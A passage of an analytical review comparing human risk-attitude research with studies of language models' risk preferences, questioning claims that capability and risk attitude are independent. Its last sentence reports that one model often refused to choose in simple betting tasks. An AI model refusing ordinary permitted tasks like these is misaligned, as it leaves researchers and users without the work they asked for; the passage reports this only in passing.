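People show a similar gap between the risk attitudes they report and their behaviour. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults. The average correlation between questionnaires and behavioural tasks was 0.06. The behavioural tasks also correlated weakly with each other, at 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the questionnaires.

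The questionnaires did point to a general appetite for risk, which was also related to real activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that when 109 of the participants repeated the tests six months later, their scores on this general factor had a correlation of 0.85 with their earlier scores. So people seem to have a fairly stable attitude to risk that a single betting task measures badly.

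A much larger analysis by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, supports this. It combined data on 358 measures from about 579,000 people. Questionnaires about willingness to take risks correlated with each other at 0.41 on average, and behavioural tasks at 0.20. The correlation between different types of measure was about 0.1 or less. Behavioural tasks were also much less reliable when people repeated them, but reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so some of the measures evidently capture different things.

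Sun and colleagues describe human risk attitude as a stable disposition that applies across situations, and compare their models to it. Human risk attitude fits that description much better when it is measured by questionnaires than by behavioural tasks like theirs. If five of their models keep the same ranking across such different tasks, they are more consistent than people usually are. Sun and colleagues could have checked this, because their human participants did the same tasks, but they don't report whether those people kept the same ranking.

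### Capability and risk attitude

Sun and colleagues conclude that capability and risk attitude are independent, because models with similar scores on standard tests had different attitudes. This shows that capability doesn't determine a model's attitude, but the two could still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though people of the same height differ greatly in weight. A test of independence would compare capability and attitude across many models. Sun and colleagues didn't calculate a correlation, and with only six models it would have been very imprecise.

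The portfolio study allows a rough comparison within model families, but it shows no consistent pattern. Llama 3.1 70B was about half as risk-averse as the 8B version in the original wording, whereas GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. The two Qwen 3 models were almost the same.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* comes closest to finding a link. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent for the same 50% chance of 20 tokens rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The paper treats 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's average payoff is 10, presumably because the test offered sure amounts only in whole tokens. The smaller models did not move steadily toward neutrality, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of it.

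The paper attributes this to newer models being more likely to calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest. If so, greater skill has changed the models' apparent attitude, at least towards gambles with stated odds. But OpenAI also changed its training between generations, so we can't conclude from the trend that capability was the cause. Claude Opus 5 is also a leading model, yet it was more risk-averse than its rivals and its choices depended more on the subject of the decision. Its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose.
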